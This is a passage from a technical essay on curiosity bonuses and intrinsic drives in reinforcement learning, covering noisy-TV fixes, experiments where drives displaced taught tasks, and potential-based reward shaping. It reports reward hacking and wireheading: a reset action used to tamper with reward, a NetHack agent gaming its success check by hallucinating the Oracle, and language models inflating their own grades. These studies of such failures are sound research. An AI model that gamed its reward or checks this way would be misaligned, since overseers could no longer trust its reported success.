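where ŝ′ is the predicted next state and η sets how much of the variance to subtract. At η = 1, a learner that has understood the black-and-white television gets 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. During training, the network minimises its squared error divided by the predicted variance, plus λ times the logarithm of that variance. The second term is a charge for predicting noise. Without it, the network could excuse any mistake by predicting a huge variance.

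In MiniGrid, the added noise barely affected these learners, but the result depended heavily on λ. In one series of runs at η = 1 and λ = 0.1, the learner found 100 new states without the noise and 92 with it. At λ = 1, it found 85 without and 5 with. Variance estimates are also least reliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious learner goes most.

Escaping the noise doesn't necessarily lead a learner to the task. In the game Bank Heist, the score rewards only robbing banks. A learner with this bonus and no taught reward found that the police don't chase a car that robs no banks, so it could explore the mazes undisturbed, in games that could last longer than the ten million steps of training. Of the five runs, two explored the maze extremely well, two explored it well, and one gave up exploring.

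A different way to separate the two starts from what the learner can infer afterwards. Someone who bets on a six and loses couldn't have predicted the loss, but can tell afterwards that the die showed another number. Given that fact, the rules of the game fully explain the result. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, turn this into a bonus. One network looks at the state *s*, the action *a* and the outcome *s′*, and produces a summary *z* of whatever was unpredictable. A second network f reconstructs the outcome from *s*, *a* and *z*. The bonus has two parts:

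‖s′ − f(s, a, z)‖² + log [ p(z | s, a) / p(z) ]

The first part is large when the learner cannot explain the outcome even in hindsight. If the bonus had only this part, the summary network could make it zero by copying the entire outcome into *z*. The second part prevents that, because it grows when *z* contains anything that the state and action already predict. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the whole bonus falls to zero once the networks are optimal, provided they can represent the world exactly.

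One experiment compared BYOL-Explore, an existing curiosity method, with a version that added the hindsight method, in a maze where doing nothing covered the next image in random pixels. The agent using BYOL-Explore almost immediately began choosing to do nothing, and it kept doing so. Random network distillation also did much worse with the noise. The hindsight version explored as well as it had without the noise, though each result comes from only three runs.

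### Paying for improvement

An agent rewarded for learning progress gets no reward for watching static. Two recent versions of this bonus are *Learning Progress Monitoring*, from *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025), and *Curiosity-Critic*, from the paper of the same name (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026). *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the change as a move from rewarding what surprises the agent to rewarding what it is coming to understand. For years the obstacle was the amount of computation required. In the paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues considered such bonuses impractical at scale for this reason.

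Hou and colleagues reduce the cost by training a second network to predict the old model's error. Their bonus is

predicted log error of the old model − log error of the current model

They use a prediction because a single measured error can be low by luck, which could make the bonus negative even though the model has learned something. Under simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed noise, they prove that their bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

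One test of Learning Progress Monitoring and aleatoric mapping uses pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 is always followed by the same image again, and a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Learning Progress Monitoring's bonus fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 steps. Aleatoric mapping took about 400 steps, and until then it gave the two kinds of pair different bonuses, which could draw a learner to the random ones.

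Another test used MountainCar, in which a learner controls a car in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the car reached. In the noisy version, an extra control could freeze the car and replace the learner's observation with random numbers.

| Bonus | Cells reached without noise | Cells reached with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
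| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The clearest result is that the inverse-model features fell from near the top to the bottom. Learning Progress Monitoring's lead is less certain. Without noise, it reached fewer cells than the ensemble, and its six-point advantage with noise is small compared with the variation among its five runs (a standard deviation of 14.6 points). In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, Learning Progress Monitoring reached the most places in both noisy versions (1,434 and 1,340), but a rival method reached slightly more in the version without noise.

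Bhaskara and Wang compare the current error with the error they expect to remain when training is over:

current error − predicted final error

A network called the critic makes this prediction. After each update of the world model, the critic trains on the remaining error. Its task is easier than the world model's because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict, not what will happen. Its estimate also includes errors that the model is too limited to eliminate, so a good critic should stop the bonus for the bunch of keys as well as for the television. Schmidhuber's two bonuses of 1991 are special cases. Rewarding raw error is equivalent to predicting a final error of zero, and rewarding one-step improvement is equivalent to treating the error after a single update as final.

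Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 900 squares. Each square in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each square in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well the world model predicted the fixed patterns, averaging over five runs.

| Bonus | Final error on the fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
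| Random network distillation, using the position | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, using the pixels | 6.84 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |

A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of 7.07, so the learner with the raw-error bonus had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. Random network distillation did well or badly depending on whether its input contained the noise. The one-step improvement bonus uses the same principle as the critic but did worse than random movement, so that principle is evidently not enough if the estimate of improvement is too noisy.

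Even with the critic, the learner spent only 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 95% for a version that knew the true noise level. The grid has no walls, which favours random movement. The learner also wasn't taught a task. How the method performs in larger environments is still unknown.

### Noise that the agent already understands

All of these repairs help a network distinguish random outcomes from those it hasn't yet learned to predict. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) assumes this problem is solved. The agent has a perfect predictor, knows exactly how random everything is and finds the best policy for its reward. Several common drives still lead it to ignore the most useful evidence.

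The example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the first step, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspecting and playing. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then stays off. If it plays, the display stays on, but it doesn't learn whether the alarm will ring. The display shows a digit, which the agent controls with a button, and a colour, which depends on a fair coin toss. The agent knows these rules from the start, so it can learn nothing from the display. It can observe the alarm in both modes.

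Inspecting provides strictly better evidence. An agent that has inspected can make up a realistic record of the display by tossing coins, but an agent that has played can't make up the answer about the alarm. Viteri and colleagues measure the loss by how badly the agent does at reproducing that answer in the worst case. If it inspects with probability *s*, the error is

(1 − s) / 2

An agent that never inspects has an error of 1/2, no better than a coin toss. Waiting doesn't help, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might ring later or never ring at all.

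Three kinds of drive favour the display:

- **Counts.** After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but zeros, and the bonus for them wears off. The active display keeps producing a wider range of observations. Over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the particular bonus they analyse skips the inspection.
- **Surprise.** The first observation carries two bits of surprise in either mode. After that, the coin toss for the colour adds one bit every time the display changes, while a display that is off adds nothing. The agent predicts the coin perfectly, in the sense that it knows the odds, and the reward pays for the toss anyway.
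- **Empowerment.** The agent controls the digit, which gives it one bit of influence whenever the display is active. Display and alarm observations alternate, so playing yields half a bit per step on average and inspecting yields none.

In 2013, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter studied *knowledge-seeking agents*, which have no taught reward and act only to find out what kind of world they are in. They had already observed, as Viteri and colleagues note, that rewards for surprise attract such agents to noise. They also showed that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises information gain learns to predict where other courses of action would lead from its present situation. Viteri and colleagues apply a stricter standard, because theirs also counts chances the agent has already lost, such as the chance to inspect.

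Rewards for changes in belief avoid the display, but some of them fail in another way. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, which differ in four hidden bits. One action reveals all four bits at once. Another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. A reward could pay for the total amount by which the probabilities change:

Σ |new probability − old probability|

The first action moves one world's probability from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen to 0, which earns a reward of 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. With the second action, each bit rules out half of the remaining worlds and earns 1, for a total of 3. The agent gets a larger reward for the action that teaches it less, because the reward adds up the size of every change in its beliefs along the way. Information gain would instead give 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second. Its expected total depends only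 on how much uncertainty is left at the end, so receiving the same evidence in several steps doesn't increase it.

Information gain can also fail if the agent adds it up over unlimited time without discounting. In the alarm example, the agent initially gives "never" a probability of one half and divides the other half among the possible delays, with each delay half as likely as the one before. Inspecting brings some information immediately and waiting brings it gradually, but every policy eventually collects exactly two bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. With any discount factor below 1, or any fixed deadline, earlier information is worth more and the agent inspects.

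Viteri and colleagues prove that cumulative information gain is sound even without discounting if the number of possible worlds, actions and observations is finite and the agent gives every world a nonzero probability. Any policy that gathers strictly better evidence then earns strictly more reward. Infinitely many worlds require further conditions, one of which is that a sequence of possible worlds can't approach a world outside the set. The alarm example violates this condition because, as the delay grows, the worlds approach one in which the inspection indicates that the alarm will ring but it never does, and that world isn't in the set.

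The worst-case standard makes the alarm result look more serious than it would be for many purposes. After ten silent alarm observations, an agent that skipped the inspection gives a future ring a probability of only 1 in 1,025. If its initial beliefs were reasonable, it has lost little. The loss matters when a late alarm would have serious consequences or when nobody can confirm that those beliefs were reasonable. The surprise result doesn't depend on the worst-case standard. The agent's reward measures unpredictability rather than learning, so it spends its time on a display it fully understands.

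### When the taught reward is rare

Suppose the black-and-white television is in a maze with a taught reward of 1 at the exit, where the attempt ends. With a bonus weight of β = 0.01, the television gives a bonus of 0.0025 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, watching it forever is worth 0.25, while an exit *T* steps away is worth 0.99ᵀ. When *T* is 138 or more, the exit is worth less than the television, so even a learner that knows the way out gets a higher discounted total by staying. If the taught task instead gave a reward of 0.1 at every step, the television would make almost no difference.

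A smaller β helps a learner that has already found the exit. At β = 0.001, the exit is worth more than the television even when the learner is up to 367 steps from it. But a learner that has never found the exit has received only the bonus, so a smaller β just rescales its reward and leaves the television as attractive as at β = 1.

Jarrett and colleagues found that a sparse taught reward can help very little. They made Montezuma's Revenge less predictable with *sticky actions*, where the game sometimes repeats the learner's last action instead of carrying out the new one. With only its bonus, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost immediately, and adding the game's score helped only slightly. The hindsight version explored most of the rooms with or without the score. Adding the score also didn't free BYOL-Explore from the natural trap in Bank Heist.

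Even in games that reward learners more often, the score doesn't always keep them from being distracted by random images. Hou and colleagues changed Space Invaders so that idling brought up random photographs. The method that scored best on the normal game lost its entire score, while Learning Progress Monitoring lost 3.9% of its score.

The tasks to which designers usually add curiosity are therefore the ones where other rewards do the least to draw a learner away from noise. Some forms of reward shaping can keep the learner from getting stuck on noise without a richer taught reward. When people supply the taught reward, their inconsistent answers can also become a source of noise for a learner that is curious about what they want.

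## Two experiments in which a drive displaced or distorted the taught task

A learner with a drive may neglect its taught task for either of two reasons, which can produce identical behavior. In a *bad optimum*, neglecting the task earns the most total reward, so even a perfect learner would do it. The constant bonus at place B is an example for any β above 2.5. A *failed learner* would earn more by doing the task but never learns to do it.

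Some designers hope to avoid bad optima by limiting how much reward a drive can give. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* argues that objectives an agent can satisfy are likely to be much safer than ones it must maximise, because a bounded objective gives it less incentive to seek power. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether such a limit also protects the taught task. It did not in these experiments, even though doing the task gave more reward than neglecting it.

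### A drive with a fixed budget

Metoyer's drive works like hunger: needs build up, and relieving them is rewarding. The learner has three needs, each a number between 0 and 1. The need to explore drops by 0.1 whenever the learner sees a view that is new in the current attempt. Picking up an object relieves the need to grasp completely, and opening a door does the same for the need to open. All three needs start at 0.5 and rise by a fixed amount at every step. The total drive is

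D = explore² + grasp² + open²

which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The intrinsic reward for a step is the amount by which D falls, so it is negative when the needs grow. Over an attempt of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Every value of D between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel (a *telescoping* sum). Because D is never negative, the learner can earn at most 0.75 from the drive in any attempt. Discounting does not raise this limit.

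The taught tasks were two MiniGrid mazes, DoorKey-8x8 and KeyCorridorS3R1. In KeyCorridor, the learner has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Success after *t* steps gives a reward of 1 − 0.9*t*/T, where T is the time limit (640 steps in DoorKey and 270 in KeyCorridor). A typical shortest solution in DoorKey takes 17 steps and earns about 0.98. The bonus weight β was 1.

MiniGrid also has an action called "done", which normally has no effect in these mazes. For some learners, Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero. Taking it at the first step gives the full reward of 0.75. Each later use only restores the reward lost since the previous use. For example, if the needs grow by 1/160 per step, 16 steps raise each of them from 0 to 0.1 and D from 0 to 0.03. The learner loses 0.03 in reward over those steps and regains it by taking the action again. Using such an action is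 a form of *wireheading*, or tampering with one's own reward signal.

### Two successes in 80 runs

Metoyer trained the learners with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts action probabilities using recent experience. Each run lasted two million steps, and Metoyer counted it as solved if the learner succeeded in at least 90% of attempts over the last tenth of training. Some runs used *advantage normalisation*, which rescales the learning signal so that it has the same spread in each small batch of experience.

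| Maze | Need growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, that makes 71 of 80 without the reset and 2 of 80 with it.

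At the slower growth rate, the failed learners pressed the reset on only 6% or 10% of steps, and at the faster rate on 27% or 19%. A learner choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14%. Their overall behaviour stayed close to random, with a typical policy entropy between 1.84 and 1.94 out of a possible 1.95. They picked up the key in most attempts but opened the door in only 14–17% of them, and usually ran out of time. Metoyer therefore does not describe this as PPO learning to tamper. PPO failed to learn the task, and it pressed the reset more often when the needs grew faster.

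Without the reset, the same drive helped. With normalisation on, learners trained on the taught reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the drive at the slower growth rate raised this to 20, and adding the reset as well lowered it to 1. Most of the benefit came from the rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which are steps towards the goal. A drive with only the need to explore did worse than an ordinary count bonus.

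The nine failures at the faster growth rate without a reset had a different cause: the learners kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. When the needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 learners did this. The strategy was poor even when measured by intrinsic reward. At a growth rate of 1/20, learners that did this lost between 1.3 and 1.5 in intrinsic reward per attempt, because their other two needs stayed near the maximum.

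### Solving the maze would have earned more

An attempt that fails earns no task reward, so it is worth at most 0.75. If a successful attempt is worth more, solving the maze scores higher on the objective than failing. Metoyer checked this after the experiments by finding the shortest solution on 200 random layouts of each maze and replaying it with the drive switched on. At the growth rates used with the reset, the learner could press once at the start, sometimes press again just before the goal, and otherwise follow the shortest path. After discounting, the best such attempt earned at least 1.46 on every layout of DoorKey and 1.56 on every layout of KeyCorridor.

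The trained learners typically earned 0.69 to 0.72 on the same DoorKey layouts. They collected 93–96% of the reward available from the drive and almost none from the task. Metoyer also computed the exact best policy for a smaller maze with two of the needs. In that maze, the reset raised the best achievable reward by only 0.012 at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one. Even so, the reset was enough to stop PPO from learning the task.

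The calculation assumes that the learner can see the whole maze, while the real learners saw only a 7 × 7 patch. This limited view can't be the main reason for the failure, because learners with the same view but no reset solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs. Learners with the reset could have followed the same policies by never pressing it.

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. A learner that acts at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey attempt. This keeps its needs low and probably collects most of the 0.75, so the learner has little left to learn from the drive except when to press. Each press also changes the reward immediately, while the reward for reaching the goal is rare. When PPO rescales a batch, the frequent rewards determine the scale, and the occasional success may have too little effect on the policy.

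Training records fit part of this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey learners with a reset reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had made noticeable progress on the task before getting worse, so most never learned it. The suggestion about rescaling is harder to assess, because learners with a reset also failed without normalisation, but so did all 20 learners trained on the taught reward alone.

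### A price on pressing

Metoyer then penalised the learner for each press, using the slower growth rate with normalisation on. With a penalty of 0.01, learners solved DoorKey in 3 of 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.1 or 1, they solved it in all 20. Seven of the learners at 0.1 still pressed at least once per attempt on average, but this no longer kept them from the goal. They learned more slowly, with a success rate of 60% averaged over all of training, compared with 90% for learners without a reset.

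The objective already favoured solving the maze, so the penalty must have worked by changing what PPO learned from early, nearly random behaviour. A rough calculation suggests how. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing on one step in seven throughout a long attempt subtracts about 0.14 from the total reward at a penalty of 0.01 per press, and about 1.4 at a penalty of 0.1. Only the larger loss exceeds the 0.75 that the drive can add, so at that penalty random pressing loses reward overall and PPO has a strong signal to stop. The experiments included no penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, so they don't show exactly what size of penalty produces the change.

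Metoyer had expected the penalty of 0.1 for using the reset to fail. On the smaller maze, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty passes about 0.011, but Metoyer had recorded a prediction that PPO would keep pressing it and solve the maze in only 3 of 20 runs.

This was one of nine failed hypotheses out of the 23 that Metoyer recorded before running the experiments. Several others concerned learners that kept dropping and picking up the key:

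- A formula combining need growth, discount factor and bonus weight was supposed to predict how many learners would do this. It predicted at most 2 of 10 when the discount factor was lower, and 7 of 10 did.
- Learners were supposed to fall into the habit because they discovered it before they found the goal. Starting them in the goal room early in training made no difference: 10 of 20 fell into it, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise.
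- The habit was supposed to appear in KeyCorridor too, in 12 of 20 runs at the fastest growth rate. No learner there still had it at the end of training.

The prediction that the reset would displace the task held in both mazes, and the effect in KeyCorridor was stronger than expected (no successes instead of six). The effect is therefore better established than any explanation of it. But the evidence comes from only two small mazes and one algorithm, PPO, with mostly fixed settings. Metoyer did not vary the small reward PPO gives for keeping choices random, which could matter a great deal because the failed policies are almost random.

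### An Oracle seen while hallucinating

A drive can also make a learner more capable and still lead it away from the task. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, found this in NetHack, a game about exploring a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters. They wanted a drive that reflected some knowledge of the game, unlike a novelty bonus, so they used the language model Llama 2 as the source of that knowledge.

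NetHack often describes events in short messages, such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues had Llama 2 compare 500,000 pairs of game observations by their messages and choose the one that suggested better play, or neither. They then trained a reward model on these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. During play, the drive pays

score of the message / N³

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current attempt. The second appearance pays an eighth as much as the first. Messages in the lower half of the scores pay nothing. Some of the highest-scoring messages report opening doors, finding hidden passages and killing monsters. Others ask whether the player wants to eat a corpse.

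Learners received a taught reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down. Learners trained on this reward alone never found the Oracle, and adding a random network distillation bonus did not help. When the new drive was added to the taught reward, learners succeeded in about 30% of attempts.

Klissarov and colleagues watched the games and saw that the learner almost never left the first level. After surviving there for thousands of steps, it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, killed it and ate the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as other, randomly chosen characters. The learner then stayed close to a monster without attacking it, even if the monster attacked. Eventually the monster appeared as the Oracle, and the program that checks for success recorded that the learner had reached its goal.

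It is not clear how much luck this took. A reader commenting on *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, a post about the discovery, calculated that a player would need to spend about 137 turns beside a monster for a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and a beginner would be unlikely to survive that long. The reader wondered whether the program checks only for the symbol @, which the Oracle shares with about 80 other characters. If so, a matching character would appear about one turn in five, by the same arithmetic.

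### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that a learner behaves acceptably when it optimises either of two rewards alone, but in unwanted ways when it optimises their sum. The learner played cautiously, fought monsters and lived longer when it had only the drive, and it never discovered the trick when it had only the taught reward.

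The term makes the taught reward sound slightly better than it was, because the program accepted a hallucinated Oracle as a real one, whatever other rewards the learner received. A learner trained on that reward alone behaved acceptably only because it never got far enough to exploit the flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar explanation, in which the drive made the learner's search more powerful and exposed the learner to rarer parts of the game.

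The messages that the drive rewards fit this explanation, since killing monsters and finding corpses to eat are both parts of the trick. The last part of the trick is to leave a monster alone, which the drive probably didn't teach because it rewards killing monsters. The agent must have learned that part largely from the taught reward. The drive didn't outweigh the taught reward either. Klissarov and colleagues multiplied the drive by 0.1 and the taught reward by 10, which is equivalent to β = 0.01.

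In NetHack, the drive taken from the largest version of Llama 2 led learners to "find" the Oracle much more consistently than drives from two smaller versions did. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) also linked greater capability to more exploitation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards, and more capable agents generally earned more of the flawed reward but did worse by the measure the designers cared about. The change was sudden in four of the nine cases.

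As a check, Klissarov and colleagues changed the task so that reaching the Oracle counted only if the learner was not hallucinating. Learners with both rewards still succeeded, though less often, so the same drive could help a learner do the intended task once this flaw in the taught reward was fixed.

Rewording the instructions to Llama 2 also removed the trick, even with the flaw still in place. The new instructions meant almost the same as the old ones, but they called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for comments on uncertainty and asked which message was more likely to show improvement. Learners with the resulting drive went down into the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. In the post on the discovery, the researchers conclude that engineers may hardly be able to predict whether a system like this will behave as intended. The result also complicates the explanation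 based on capability, because both drives made learners capable enough to succeed but led them to different parts of the game, and so to different ways of earning the same reward. It is hard to know from only one rewording how common such reversals are.

The drive also sometimes improved behaviour. In NetHack the player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points. Learners trained on the game score killed their pet in 99% of games, while those trained on the drive alone did so in 33% and still scored higher.

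### Later cases

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) reran Motif with newer Llama models in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. They kept the original Oracle task and noted that learners can solve it by reward hacking. Learners again succeeded far more often with the drive than without it. But the success rate counts hallucinated Oracles as well as real ones, so the new runs don't confirm that learners repeated the hallucination trick.

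Dharna and colleagues describe a similar failure in a Minecraft agent from OpenAI, which first learned to imitate human players from videos and then received rewards for obtaining items. If the agent selected an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough, the item appeared without being made. The agent couldn't use the item but was still rewarded for it. A version that had also trained specifically on the first few minutes of human games did not develop this habit. As with the reworded instructions in NetHack, what the agent had learned beforehand affected whether it exploited the flaw.

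Combining rewards can also go wrong when none of them is a drive. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language-model agent trained on a weighted sum of five rewards, one for correct answers and four for good working habits, such as supporting answers with evidence and avoiding redundant steps. Around training step 1,302, accuracy began to fall while the scores for good habits kept rising. The agent earned each reward independently, so its total could increase even as its answers got worse.

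### Telling the two failures apart

A designer has to compare the total reward for what the learner does with the total for the intended behaviour to tell whether the reward favours the wrong behaviour or the learner has failed to maximise it. In DoorKey, the intended behaviour earned about twice as much, so a better learning algorithm would have solved the maze. The penalty for pressing helped an ordinary algorithm solve it.

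In NetHack, the learner earns the same 50 points for finding a hallucinated Oracle as for finding the real one, and it can reach the hallucinated one without leaving the first level. A better learner would have no reason to prefer the real Oracle, and might exploit this flaw in the reward more reliably. Lowering β far enough would stop the exploit, but it would also remove the help that the learner needs to succeed at all. The remedy is to correct the taught reward, as the modified task did.

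Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, study a clearer case of a bad optimum and work out conditions under which controlling one's own reward signal earns strictly more than doing the task. They rewarded two language models based on grades the models gave themselves. The grades rose substantially without a matching gain in accuracy, especially on ambiguous tasks such as summarising. Capping the reward would not remove the incentive to inflate grades if inflating them were still the easiest way to reach the cap.

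Some forms of reward shaping guarantee that adding a drive leaves the best policy for the taught reward unchanged, but that guarantee alone would not have prevented either main failure. In DoorKey, the best policy already solved the maze, but PPO didn't learn it. In NetHack, the best policy for the taught reward may well be to eat the yellow mold.

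## Methods for keeping a drive from changing the taught task

Even a bonus for progress can teach a learner the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a learner to ride a bicycle to a goal, with a bonus for riding towards it and no penalty for riding away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short road on which every move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If each move towards the goal gives an extra 3, a step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1, so the learner can gain reward for ever by repeating them.

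Subtracting 3 from the reward for each move away from the goal fixes the problem. The two steps then give a total reward of −2, as they did without the bonus. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the general rule that, in tasks without discounting, the bonuses and penalties around any loop must add up to zero.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this rule into a theorem. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and pays the following bonus for a move from *s* to *s′*:

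F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever the potentials are, the best policies for the taught reward plus F are exactly the best policies for the taught reward alone.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a learner can reach the end of a task by two three-step routes. The starting state has potential 2 and the end has potential 0.

| Potentials along the route | Bonus at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10, 0 | 2.5, 4, −10 | 2.5 + 3.6 − 8.1 = −2 |
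| 2, 1, 4, 0 | −1.1, 2.6, −4 | −1.1 + 2.34 − 3.24 = −2 |

As with Metoyer's drive, the sum telescopes, leaving only the starting potential. Both routes lose 2, so the choice between them depends only on the taught reward. The same cancellation happens for every policy, so, as Klassen points out, nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

The same thing happens in the two-place example. If place B has a potential of 5 and place A has a potential of 0, with γ at 0.99, moving to B adds 4.95 to the reward, and every further step at B subtracts 0.05. Over an unlimited stay, those deductions have a discounted total of exactly 4.95, so the learner gains nothing by moving to B and staying there.

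The potential at the end of an attempt has to be zero, or at least the same for every ending. If both routes stopped one step earlier, the bonuses would total 6.1 on the first and 1.24 on the second, so the learner would get a larger bonus for finishing in the state with the higher potential. Marek Grześ pointed this out in 2017 and set the final potential to zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus, except one that only rescales the reward, can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has no other safe choice.

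A bonus with a fixed total can still help a learner by hinting at which states are valuable. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora shows that a learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. Experience can therefore correct the hint. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, which the designer rarely knows.

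### Turning curiosity into a potential

Ordinary curiosity bonuses don't have this form. F depends only on the two states, while a count bonus also depends on how often the learner has visited them, and the bonus from random network distillation changes every time the second network trains. These bonuses are also never negative, so no later penalty cancels the reward they add.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert them. Define the potential at each moment as minus the discounted total of the bonuses still to come in the attempt. Every bonus is then a difference of potentials, and the algorithm never has to know the potentials, because it needs only the bonus itself. The one remaining problem is the end of the attempt. If the attempt ends at step N, the best policies stay the same as long as the expected value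 of

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

does not depend on the action the learner takes at step *t*.

Their method, *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), meets this boundary condition by giving the bonuses as usual and subtracting them all at the last step. With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 and 0.5 in the first two steps of three, PBIM subtracts 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 = 1.79 at the last step. Discounted to the start, this subtraction is 1.45, which equals the discounted value of the two bonuses (1 + 0.45).

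The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the learner's later actions. Novelty and prediction-error bonuses meet this condition, but most empowerment bonuses do not, because the bonus for a state depends partly on what the learner does from there.

A large penalty at the end of an attempt can also teach the learner that the final state is bad, even though the goal is usually there. A normalised version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus from every step, so that the final penalty averages zero.

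Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the method to *generalised reward matching* (GRM), which can subtract each bonus at any later step. The version they tested subtracts it D steps after it is given, or at the end of the attempt if that is sooner. A very long delay makes this version equivalent to PBIM, and a delay of zero cancels the bonus before it has any effect. They also proved that every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policies can be written as a form of GRM.

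The delay between the bonus and its deductions matters because the bonus guides exploration only until the learner discovers that the deductions cancel it. A long delay makes this harder to discover, but it also makes the learner slower to unlearn false lessons.

Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on DoorKey-8x8, with at most 640 steps per attempt, a discount factor of 0.995 and a count bonus of 0.025/n for the *n*th visit to a square within an attempt. Standing still can increase the agent's total reward in this setup, because waiting one step reduces the task reward by at most 0.005 through delay, while a second count on the same square adds 0.0125.

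| Bonus | Average steps per attempt at the end | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 634.8 | did not converge |
| Count bonus | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM | 634.7 | did not converge |
| PBIM, normalised | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 37.5 | 1.67 million |
| GRM, D = 1 | 35.7 | 5.86 million |

The count bonus made the maze solvable, but the learner took longer than necessary to finish it. Most of the converted bonuses removed much of that delay. PBIM without normalisation did no better than no bonus, even though the theorem also applies to it. The results appear to come from one training run per setting, with 16 copies of the maze in parallel, so small differences between the GRM versions mean little.

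Another experiment used a task where a bonus could only do harm. In cliff walking, a learner has to cross a small grid without stepping off the edge, and the best route takes 13 moves. A learner without a bonus found this route in about 500 attempts. A learner with a random network distillation bonus needed about 4,000 attempts to reach similar rewards. Learners using the normalised versions of PBIM and GRM learned about as fast as the one without a bonus.

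### A guarantee that fails in a long game

Small grids are an easy test for PBIM because attempts are short. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PBIM and GRM on Montezuma's Revenge, where the learner needs the bonus to score consistently. With random network distillation converted by PBIM, the learner never scored a point. PBIM's deduction has to make up for all the discounting since the bonus, so at γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus from the first step of a 1,000-step attempt takes a deduction about 23,000 times as large at the last step. GRM worked best with a one-step delay, but still did significantly worse than the unconverted bonus.

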